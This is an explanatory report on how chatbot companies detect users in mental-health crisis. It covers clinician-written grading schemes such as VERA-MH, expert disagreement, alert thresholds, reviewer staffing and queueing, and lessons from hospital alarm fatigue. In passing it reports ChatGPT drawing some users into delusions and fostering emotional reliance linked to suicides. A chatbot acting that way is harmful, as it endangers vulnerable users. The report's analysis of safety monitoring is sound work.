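In OpenAI's list of steps, outside experts first appear at step three, after OpenAI has written its definitions and started measuring. That is rather late, because people who are given a finished draft tend to correct it and seldom ask whether it describes the right problem. But the steps repeat, and clinicians also gave OpenAI general guidance on its approach, so experts may have been involved earlier than step three.

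OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them contributed. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, and others analysed ChatGPT's replies or rated their safety. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies, comparing a new version of GPT-5 with earlier models. They found fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o in all three areas:

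| Area | Replies reviewed | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

OpenAI chose difficult conversations for this exercise, so the results do not show how often ChatGPT replies badly in ordinary use. It also ran automated tests, in which 91% of the new model's replies about self-harm and suicide were acceptable, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead, so neither set of results can confirm the other.

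Clinicians grading the chatbot's replies agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. A detector needs a separate test, in which clinicians read whole conversations and decide which ones should have raised an alert.

### VERA-MH

Clinicians can't grade every new version of every chatbot by hand, so Spring Health, a mental health company, has built a test called VERA-MH, in which clinicians write the marking scheme and software applies it. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. One language model plays a user, following a persona that clinicians wrote, and talks to the chatbot under test. A second model, the judge, then marks the conversation on five dimensions. In the current wording, these cover whether the chatbot detects a possible suicide risk, asks about it, guides the user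 to human care, keeps a supportive tone and respects the limits of being an AI.

The first judge was too lenient. When 15 clinicians rated an early set of simulated conversations, the judge matched their ratings 60% of the time on validating and collaborating with the user, but only 41% on probing the risk. The clinicians also disagreed with one another. Without this comparison, Spring Health's test would have made chatbots look safer than clinicians thought they were.

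The developers responded by breaking the marking scheme into narrow questions. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. Each concerns a specific failing, such as not giving a crisis number. The judge starts each dimension with the most serious failings and stops at the first one it finds, so a developer can see which failing lowered the chatbot's mark. The researchers report that this structure made clinicians agree more with one another and with the judge.

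Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested an intermediate version in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience reviewed 90 simulated conversations. Each conversation was rated by three of them on all five dimensions, from best practice to high potential for harm. The clinicians' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The main judge, GPT-4o, scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority verdict, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

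These are good results for a subject with no settled standard, but the judges were weaker on the most harmful category, which matters most. Depending on the model, they caught only 77% to 85% of the ratings that a majority of the clinicians put there. A chatbot could therefore do something dangerous and still get a clean report. The clinicians were unanimous on 336 of the 450 judgments, but when two of them disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm.

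All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, trained together and received feedback during the study, which may have raised their agreement. The simulated users were also a weakness, because clinicians' ratings of how openly they disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. People who only hint at suicide are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, so a test with too few of them will be too easy.

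VERA-MH has since grown from 10 personas to 100, so the validation figures describe the earlier, smaller test. Clinicians gave 90% of the new personas some level of suicide risk. That mix is sensible for finding failures, but a company could not use it to estimate how many false alarms its detector would raise among ordinary users. VERA-MH also covers only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups or handovers to a human, so a company would need to write separate questions to test those.

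### What an agreement figure means

OpenAI's 71% to 77% and VERA-MH's 0.77 measure different things. OpenAI reported how often clinicians gave the same answer, while VERA-MH's figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two clinicians each grade the same 100 replies, and each accepts 80 and rejects 20. They both accept 67 of them and both reject 7, so they agree on 74%. If they had handed out the same numbers of verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on about 68%, made up of 64% joint acceptances and 4% joint rejections. Their agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved, is

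(0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19.

If each clinician had instead accepted 50 replies, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 74% would give a score of 0.48. The full formula for alpha includes a small correction for sample size, but neither result changes at two decimal places. OpenAI did not say how often its clinicians chose each verdict, so its percentages could reflect weak or moderate agreement.

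Scores on a scale often need another statistic, the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. Suppose one psychiatrist gives four replies 5, 4, 4 and 3, while another gives them 3, 2, 2 and 1. Both rank the replies in the same order, but the version of the ICC that requires the scores themselves to match is only 0.25, because most of the variation comes from the second psychiatrist being two points stricter. A low ICC can therefore mean either that experts disagree about which replies are better, or that they agree about the order but not about what is good enough.

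### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found far less agreement than Spring Health did. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD, and collected replies from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 replies on eight qualities, using a five-point scale with written descriptions. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice cases. They did not know which model had written which reply.

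The ICC ranged from 0.087 for how well a reply explained an AI's limits to 0.295 for active listening. The researchers treat anything under 0.40 as poor. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 across all ratings and −0.20 for explaining an AI's limits, which is less agreement than expected by chance.

Interviews afterwards helped explain the gap. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and was generally satisfied if a reply avoided it. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a cold but safe reply would make someone close the chat. Expert C wanted replies to take account of the user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so Expert C scored 332 of the 360 replies 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A scored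 4.

The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different but defensible clinical philosophies. The interviews support this, especially on boundaries, but the rest of the evidence is less clear. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study didn't measure how consistent each one's scoring was. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high score on the two harm scales means more harm or less, which makes it hard to tell how Expert C's views on harm fit with the strict marks elsewhere. According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, but in the paper's own figures, disagreement was slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. Typical disagreement was around half a point on the five-point scale, even for the most contested topics.

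Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, cannot represent their profession, and Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can happen. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* (July 2026) adds that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference and found opinion split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The article gives no figures for the poll, but the reported split makes it less likely that the researchers chose three unusual people.

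Spring Health's clinicians agreed much more, with an alpha of 0.77, because they shared an employer, had more coaching, and used a marking scheme that had already settled some of the contested questions. Under VERA-MH, for example, a chatbot that never mentions being an AI counts as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. Experts A and C could both have applied that rule consistently while at least one of them thought it was wrong. High agreement shows that people can follow a guide, but a company still needs to ask whether the guide is good.

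### Why averages can mislead

Jafari told Stanford that averaging expert ratings ends up "steering your model toward no one's ideal at all." For example, if two psychiatrists rate a reply to a suicidal user, one might give it a 5 because it keeps the person talking, and the other a 1 because it doesn't push hard enough for emergency help. Another reply might get a 3 from both. Both replies average 3, but the psychiatrists agree that the second is mediocre, while the first is either excellent or dangerous. A model trained on the averages cannot learn this difference.

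The same thing happens with detectors. If half the experts would raise an alert whenever a user says they wish they wouldn't wake up, and half would wait for signs of a plan, the average label is 0.5. Whether the user gets an alert then depends on where an engineer happens to set the threshold. A majority vote gives a cleaner label but discards the experts' disagreement.

The usual remedy is adjudication, in which the experts discuss the cases on which they differ and agree on an answer, or a senior colleague decides. This works well when the disagreement comes from a mistake, such as overlooking a sentence near the end of a long chat. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it can resolve differences in clinical philosophy, because one expert would have to give up their own, and because long discussion may produce conformity instead of better judgment. They may be too pessimistic about calibration,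 given how much VERA-MH seems to have gained from narrower questions. Even so, adjudicators should record each expert's judgment before the discussion, so that others can tell which agreements the experts reached independently.

Keeping separate labels preserves that information. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, then storing it with each of their ratings. Engineers can train a model to predict how each group would judge a new case, and treat a predicted disagreement as a reason to involve a person. This is more expensive, and it doesn't settle whether the software should raise an alert when the groups disagree.

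The company can answer that question with a written policy that states its approach and who chose it. For example, it might send a helpline message whenever a user says they wish not to wake up, but ask a reviewer to consider contacting someone only if there are also signs of a plan. Outsiders can then criticise the choice, which they cannot do when it is hidden in an average. However, the company may pick whichever expert view suits its business.

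These remedies work best together. Experts can correct clear mistakes and keep their separate labels where they still disagree, and the company can then set a policy for each intervention. For mild, reversible steps, the company can reasonably follow the experts who would act sooner. When experts are divided about whether a kind of case justifies notifying a relative, the company should not decide by the detector's score alone, and should tell reviewers that the experts disagree.

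Whichever approach a company chooses, its errors will affect some users more than others. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict rules may cut off people who have no other support, while permissive ones may fail those in an acute crisis. Psychiatrists can describe that trade-off, but patients and carers also have a claim to be heard on it.

### Retraining on reviewers' decisions

Experts' labels help to build the first detector, and reviewers produce more labels once it is running. Every time a reviewer confirms or dismisses an alert, the company gains an example of a dangerous or harmless case. Engineers can add these examples to the training data, retrain the detector, and check the new version against a fixed set of cases that experts labelled separately. If reviewers keep dismissing alerts about crime novels, the detector should gradually produce fewer of those alerts.

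This only works if engineers interpret reviewers' decisions correctly. A reviewer may dismiss a case because it is harmless, because there is too little information or because nothing useful can be done. Only the first reason is evidence that the detector was wrong. If reviewers approve most alerts out of habit, training on their decisions will reinforce the detector's mistakes. And if an alert leads to help and the user recovers, someone who reads the case later may take the recovery as proof that the alarm was false. Reviewers should therefore record their reasons and base the label on what they knew when the alert arrived.

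The disagreements discussed above also affect classifiers trained on expert labels. Jafari and colleagues warn that such safety classifiers will inherit contested judgments as if they were facts. If each decision is stored with the reviewer's identity and the version of the guide, engineers can at least find out whether the detector has learned one reviewer's habits.

A larger problem is that reviewers normally see only the cases that raised an alert. The illustrative detector in the first section found 630 of the 700 people in danger. Retraining the detector on its alerts can help it separate those 630 from the 9,993 false alarms, but the alerts include no examples of the 70 people it missed.

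Those 70 people may have something in common, such as only hinting at their plans or writing in a language the original experts did not read. If so, the detector will keep missing people like them however many alerts the reviewers process. It may even get worse, because engineers often need more examples of harmless conversations and may take them from chats that raised no alert. The 70 people's chats would then enter the training data marked as harmless.

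The company's own figures would not show this, because every dangerous case that its reviewers knew about would have come from an alert. The detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure was 90%. To find the missed cases, reviewers have to read some conversations that raised no alert. Complaints such as Brooks's are another source. Clinicians can also write new cases of the type that seems to be missing, although the trouble with VERA-MH's simulated users suggests that people who only hint are hard to imitate.

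### Advice and authority

Experts can do this work well and still have no say in whether the product goes ahead. When OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, it said the council would advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, Altman had not told employees about the post beforehand.

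All eight members of the council objected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which draws on the same reporting. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way in. One member, citing suicides among people who had grown attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach." OpenAI continued anyway. At one point its age-checking software was mistaking minors for adults about 12% of the time, which would have let those minors in.

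OpenAI postponed the launch in early March 2026. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely, saying it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report based on the Financial Times, mentions resistance from staff and investors but not from the council. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date.

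The research OpenAI wanted concerns one of the council's main worries, so the advice may have had some effect. It was clearly not a veto, since work continued after a unanimous objection. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that a proposal for break reminders from OpenAI's own safety researchers had also waited for months. The company can hold back a product when its leaders are persuaded. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September, though that was the company's own decision.

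Giving an outside panel a general veto has drawbacks. Its members may know little about the engineering, they do not answer for the consequences of delay, and the psychiatrists' study suggests that another panel might reach a different view. Narrower powers would avoid most of these problems. The company could require a named clinician on its staff to approve any intervention that contacts a relative or the police, and a unanimous objection from outside advisers could pause a launch until the chief executive answers it in writing. The advisers would need to see the test results before the company announces a launch date.

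## Setting alert thresholds to match reviewers' time

After experts define the harm and engineers build the detector, the company has to choose an alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but gives reviewers more to read, so the company has to choose the threshold and the size of the review team together.

### Ten million conversations a week

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a week, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The detector has 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate, half that of the example detector in the first section.

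It raises an alert on 900 of the dangerous conversations and about 50,000 of the harmless ones. Precision is 1.8%, so reviewers read about 56 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. At ten minutes per conversation, this takes about 8,500 hours a week. If each reviewer can spend 30 hours a week on cases and the rest on training, breaks and meetings, the company needs about 280 reviewers.

Nearly all of that work comes from harmless conversations. If the false-positive rate were 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the company would need another 56 reviewers. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, reviewers would have 100 fewer cases to read, saving less than one person's weekly hours. A company that watches only its reviewers' workload could fail to notice that its detector was missing twice as many dangerous conversations.

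The company could also shorten reviews to two minutes each, which would let 57 people read every alert. But two minutes is too short to read the weeks of history that matter in a case like Allan Brooks's.

### A second automated stage

A better option is to have software check the alerts a second time before a person sees them. This second stage could be a slower language model that reads the whole conversation. Running it on all 10 million conversations might cost too much, but it would only have to check about 51,000 alerts. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

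| | Detector only | With a second stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| True alerts | 900 | 810 |
| False alerts | about 50,000 | about 2,500 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 24% |
| Review time per week | about 8,500 hours | about 550 hours |
| Reviewers at 30 hours each | about 280 | 19 |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 100 | 190 |

The team is now small enough to recruit and train properly, but the number of missed conversations has almost doubled.

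The second stage is less clearly worthwhile than the table suggests. It saves about 7,900 hours of reading but misses 90 dangerous conversations, or one for every 88 hours saved. If a review often prevented a death, those 88 hours would be well worth spending, and the company should hire the 280 people. The case for the second stage depends partly on most reviews achieving much less than that. It also depends on privacy, since without the second stage strangers would read another 47,500 harmless conversations every week.

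Both error rates are assumptions, and the two stages may make the same mistakes. Engineers might measure the 5% on ordinary harmless conversations and then find that the second stage does much worse on the detector's actual alerts, because a second model is likely to wrongly flag the same crime novel that the detector did. If 30% of the false alerts passed the second stage, precision would be 5% and the company would need 88 reviewers instead of 19.

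Shared mistakes have the opposite effect on dangerous conversations. If the second stage overlooks only the kinds of conversation that the detector already misses, it will miss few of the 900 dangerous ones that reach it. Engineers can check both effects by testing the second stage on real alerts that experts have labelled. They can also give the second stage different information, such as earlier conversations with the same user, to make its mistakes less similar to the detector's.

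A helpline message needs no reviewer, so the chatbot could show one after every alert from the detector and send the team only the 3,310 alerts that pass the second stage. Of the 190 people whom reviewers never see, 90 would then get the message. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, described a stronger version in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. He said there was exploratory work on making it easier to message an emergency contact or call a hotline, perhaps by pressing a button instead of switching to the phone app.

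### The cut-off

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a conversation is dangerous, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. An alert does harm only if the conversation is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Doing nothing is harmful only if the conversation is dangerous, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Raising an alert is better when

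*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should raise an alert whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.1%.

The two ratios lead to different conclusions about the second stage. Of the roughly 47,600 conversations in the alerts it drops, 90 are dangerous, or 0.19%. At 199 to one, dropping these alerts as a group is right even if the company has unlimited reviewers, but at 999 to one, reviewers should read them if they have time.

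The harm assigned to a missed case should include only what an alert would have prevented. If nobody will read the case until next week, an alert about someone in danger tonight prevents very little.

The cut-off also varies with the intervention. A conversation can justify a helpline message but not a review, because a review means a stranger reads the conversation.

Any alert threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody has written that judgment down. A company that has plenty of reviewers but alerts them only when the probability of a real problem is above 10% is treating a miss as just nine times as bad as a false alarm.

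To use the rule, engineers need probabilities, and a detector's scores may not be probabilities. Perhaps only one in thirty conversations that score 0.9 is dangerous. Engineers can check by grouping conversations into bands by score, having experts label a sample from each band and counting the dangerous ones. They need to repeat this whenever they change the detector or the base rate changes. If dangerous conversations become half as common, their share of a band will fall from 3% to about 1.5%, even though the detector scores conversations the same way as before.

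### Too few reviewers

The rule so far treats reviewers' time as free. In practice, a reviewer who reads one case leaves another unread. Let *r* be the value of whatever the reviewer would otherwise have done with those ten minutes, in the same units as the other costs. The review takes up the time whether or not the conversation is dangerous, so an alert is now worthwhile when

*p* > (C_FP + *r*) / (C_FP + C_FN).

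If reviewers are waiting for work, *r* is close to zero and the cut-off barely changes. When they have a backlog, *r* is the value of the best case they have to leave unread, and the cut-off rises.

For example, suppose the 3,310 alerts that survive the second stage fall into four bands.

| Score | Alerts | Dangerous | Share dangerous | Hours to review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very high | 500 | 400 | 80% | 83 |
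| High | 800 | 280 | 35% | 133 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 167 |
| Low | 1,010 | 30 | 3% | 168 |

With a harm ratio of 199 to one, every band is far above the 0.5% cut-off, so all 3,310 alerts are worth reviewing. But if the company has only ten reviewers, they can read just 1,800 cases in their 300 hours, and should read the top two bands and half of the medium one. The lack of time raises the cut-off from 0.5% to about 10%, which makes *r* equal to the harm of 19 false alarms.

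The ten reviewers would see 730 of the 810 dangerous conversations. Cutting the team nearly in half loses only a tenth of them, because the reviewers skip the cases least likely to be real. An eleventh reviewer would read another 180 medium cases a week and find about 18 dangerous conversations. Once the team had cleared the medium band, each further reviewer would find only about five. These figures are more useful for deciding whether to hire than the average precision of 24%, which covers all the cases and doesn't show how few dangerous conversations remain among the lowest-ranked ones.

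Cases also take different amounts of time to review, so a reviewer with a backlog should start with those that offer the most benefit per minute. At the same cost ratio, a five-minute case with a 5% chance of danger is a better use of time than a twenty-minute case with a 15% chance. Reviewing the longer case does about three times as much good on average but takes four times as long.

### Why busy reviewers mean long waits

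The ten reviewers in this example work for every minute of their 300 hours, which is unrealistic. Alerts arrive at random, so reviewers get none in some hours and several at once in others. They cannot save the idle time from a quiet half-hour for the next burst.

For a single reviewer who takes cases in order, the average wait before a review begins is

service time × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where the service time is the average length of a review and *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With ten-minute reviews, this gives the following waits.

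| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes |
| 99% | 16.5 hours |

As *u* approaches 100%, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. A manager who raises a reviewer's busy time from 80% to 90% gets an eighth more work done and more than doubles the wait. Reviewers need some idle time so that urgent cases don't have to wait, even though it may look like a waste of money.

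The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the waits would be half as long, but they would still grow without limit as the reviewer got closer to being busy 100% of the time.

Many cases can also miss a time target even when the average meets it. OpenAI tries to finish its Trusted Contact reviews in under an hour. Under the same assumptions, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time would take 50 minutes on average from alert to decision, but about 30% of cases would take more than an hour. If the reviewer were busy 90% of the time, more than half would.

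When alerts arrive faster than the team can read them, the average wait keeps growing. If the ten reviewers tried to read all 3,310 alerts in order of arrival, they would fall behind by 1,510 cases a week, and after a month a new alert would wait more than three weeks. Every person in danger would then get a late response, including those whom the detector had scored highest. It would be much better to raise the threshold so that the reviewers could reach the most dangerous cases in time.

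### Shared queues and night shifts

Reviewers can shorten the waits by sharing one queue. The 3,310 alerts average about 20 an hour around the clock, and four reviewers on duty can handle 24 an hour, so they would be busy 82% of the time. The average wait would be 46 minutes if each reviewer had a separate queue, but about nine minutes if all four took the next case from a shared one, because no case would wait behind one reviewer while another sat idle. Bigger teams gain even more. For ten reviewers who are each busy 90% of the time, sharing a queue cuts the average wait from 90 minutes to under seven.

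Sharing a queue works only if every reviewer can handle every case. A company that sends self-harm cases to clinicians, threats to former police officers and Portuguese conversations to its one Portuguese speaker has split its cases into small queues again. Specialists may make better decisions, but the company will have to give them more idle time to keep waits short. It could also train reviewers to cover a second language or type of harm, so they can help when another queue gets long.

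Keeping four people on duty around the clock takes 672 hours a week, or 23 reviewers, although the reading alone would require only 19.

That still assumes alerts arrive at the same average rate day and night. If they instead arrived 50% faster than average between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m., nearly 30 would come in each hour, and four reviewers can read only 24. The backlog would reach about 22 cases by 2 a.m., and someone who triggered an alert then would wait almost an hour. The team would not catch up until about 5:30 a.m. The average wait for the week could still look acceptable, because most alerts arrive at quieter times.

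Six reviewers during those four hours would prevent the backlog, and the company would need 25 reviewers in all. An international company could have people in another time zone cover the night if they know the users' language and local emergency services. If it can't find enough of them, it could raise the threshold for review at night, but it would then miss more people when alerts are most frequent. That would be hard to defend except as a temporary measure.

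### Deciding whom to help first

Reviewing cases in order of arrival is simple, and nobody waits forever, but a person who may die tonight has to wait behind anyone who arrived earlier, even if the earlier case could wait several days.

Suppose a single reviewer is busy 90% of the time and a fifth of the cases are urgent. If the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, the average wait is 90 minutes. If the reviewer takes urgent cases first, without interrupting a review to do so, urgent cases wait an average of 11 minutes and the rest wait 110. The average over all cases is still 90 minutes. Making the other cases wait 20 minutes longer so that urgent ones wait 79 minutes less is clearly worthwhile if cases are labeled correctly.

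The benefit shrinks as more cases get the urgent label. If four in five cases are urgent, the urgent ones wait 32 minutes on average and the others wait more than five hours. Staff who want attention for their own type of case will be tempted to label it urgent, so someone has to keep the category small.

Urgency is also different from the probability of danger. A conversation with a 20% chance of being serious may need attention before one with an 80% chance if the first user mentions tonight and the second mentions next month. Reviewers can rank cases by the harm each minute of delay is likely to do, divided by the time the review will take, and start with the highest. Queueing theory shows that this order minimizes the total harm from waiting when harm grows steadily with time. In a crisis the harm may come all at once, so a deadline for each case can be a better guide.

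Ordering by urgency relies on the software twice, first to raise the alert and then to rank it. A user who only hints at suicide may get a low rank and stay at the bottom of the queue for several busy nights. Brooks would have had the same problem, because on any given day his conversation would have looked less urgent than a threat. The company can limit this by setting a maximum wait for every case, or by having one reviewer on each shift start with the oldest. Either rule slows urgent cases a little but gives reviewers a chance to notice when the ranking is wrong.

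### OpenAI's figures

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often signs of distress appeared on ChatGPT. Platformer converted the shares of users into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
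| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The figures describe ChatGPT as it was in late 2025. OpenAI called them its best current estimates and warned that later figures might not be comparable because its definitions and methods were still changing.

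Even with a perfect detector, spending ten minutes reading the conversations of each of about 1.2 million people would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 6,700 reviewers. Many of those people would not need a reviewer, since someone can show signs of suicidal intent without being in immediate danger. But a company of this size cannot have a person read every worrying conversation without hiring on the scale of a large call centre.

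OpenAI compared finding such conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The worked example has the same base rate.

The shares are higher for users than for messages because a person is counted after sending only a few worrying messages in a week. Reviewers should therefore receive one case per person instead of one per alert. Otherwise someone like Brooks could fill the queue with thousands of alerts, and several reviewers might each read a small part of the same person's messages. Grouping the alerts saves time and lets the reviewer see the pattern.

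### A small team

OpenAI has described its human review team as small at least twice. In August 2025, it said that "a small team" reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. In a later statement about its privacy dispute with The New York Times, it said that it would build fully automated systems to detect safety issues, and that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers".

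A company can set a high alert threshold to protect privacy and still hire enough reviewers to read the remaining cases promptly, because the threshold determines how many private conversations strangers read, while adding reviewers only shortens the wait for each case. Careful vetting matters when the conversations are this sensitive, but neither vetting nor privacy requires a small team.

The overloaded team in the Pulitzer Center article has millions of ChatGPT messages to review and, according to the headline, reads the darkest chats "too late to help". Even at ten seconds a message, a million messages would keep 93 people busy for a week. When a team leaves cases unread, the backlog acts as a second threshold that nobody chose, and it may exclude people in much greater danger than those whose cases the team happens to read.

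A short queue can also mean that nobody is looking for some kinds of harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that while ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the team would have missed users who showed them, however quickly it cleared its queue.

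OpenAI already pays many other people to read chats. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked internal documents that people read users' prompts to help improve the company's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, puts the number of contractors in the hundreds. The worked example needs a team of roughly that size if it has no second stage. OpenAI could not simply reassign these contractors to safety review, because judging a suicide risk takes different training and the authority to act. But since it already pays so many people to read chats, it could probably recruit a larger safety team, and the argument that privacy requires a small one is weaker.

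Outsiders can't easily tell whether the safety team has since caught up. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure. About 15 referrals a week could come from a few hundred careful reviews or from a backlog of many thousands. OpenAI plans to begin publishing safety reports in early 2027. To show whether the team is large enough, those reports would need to include the number of cases waiting for review, the share that nobody reads, and how long the slowest tenth of cases take, with separate figures for nights.

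## What hospital alert systems show about volume and expert review

Hospitals also use software to identify patients in danger, and they usually learn whether those patients survived. AI companies have published very little about what happens to users after an alert, so hospital studies are the best available test of two ideas that a review team depends on. One is that too many alerts make people stop responding. The other is that patients do better when an expert reads the alerts and can act on them.

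### Alarms in intensive care

Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to alerts and respond to them less because they receive many, most of them false or useless. In the United States it became a public issue in 2010, when a patient died at a prestigious medical centre after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

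Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) cite that case in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

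Nurse researchers then examined 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat registered only faintly on most of the monitor's sensors, produced 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the alarms from other patients were also false.

Many true alarms were useless too. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can kill, but under the treatment guidelines an episode shorter than 30 seconds does not need drugs. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for it. If we exclude one patient whose implanted device kept correcting the problem, 168 of the alarms were true, and 12 of those were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more. Those 12 came from six patients in mortal danger, five of whom died. A nurse who ignored every one of these alarms would have been right more than 99% of the time,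 which helps explain how good nurses come to ignore them.

The hospital could have prevented many of the alarms. One patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135 while the alarm threshold was 130. Nobody raised the threshold, and the patient set off more than 30,000 alarms in six days. For another rhythm that needs no treatment, the manufacturer's default was a silent message, but the hospital had chosen a sound, which staff heard 4,361 times. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on. A chatbot company should therefore check which users and settings produce its alerts before it hires more reviewers or replaces the detector.

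Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, reports that responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time and that the overload can lead nurses to react late or not at all. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses sometimes switch alarms off inappropriately. It also says that the main US hospital accreditor and the Food and Drug Administration have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

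This evidence comes from observation and from investigations after something went wrong. It strongly supports the conclusion that alert fatigue is real and can cause deaths, but it does not show how many alerts a person can handle before their work suffers. A company would need that number to plan a review team.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic, a medical records software company, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

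In 2021, a University of Michigan team published an independent test of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model raised alerts on 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

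Most correct alerts added little. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that in only 7% of sepsis cases the model flagged a patient whom a clinician had missed.

Epic had reported much better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about when sepsis begins. The timing matters to patients and nurses because an alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered treatment interrupts staff without helping the patient.

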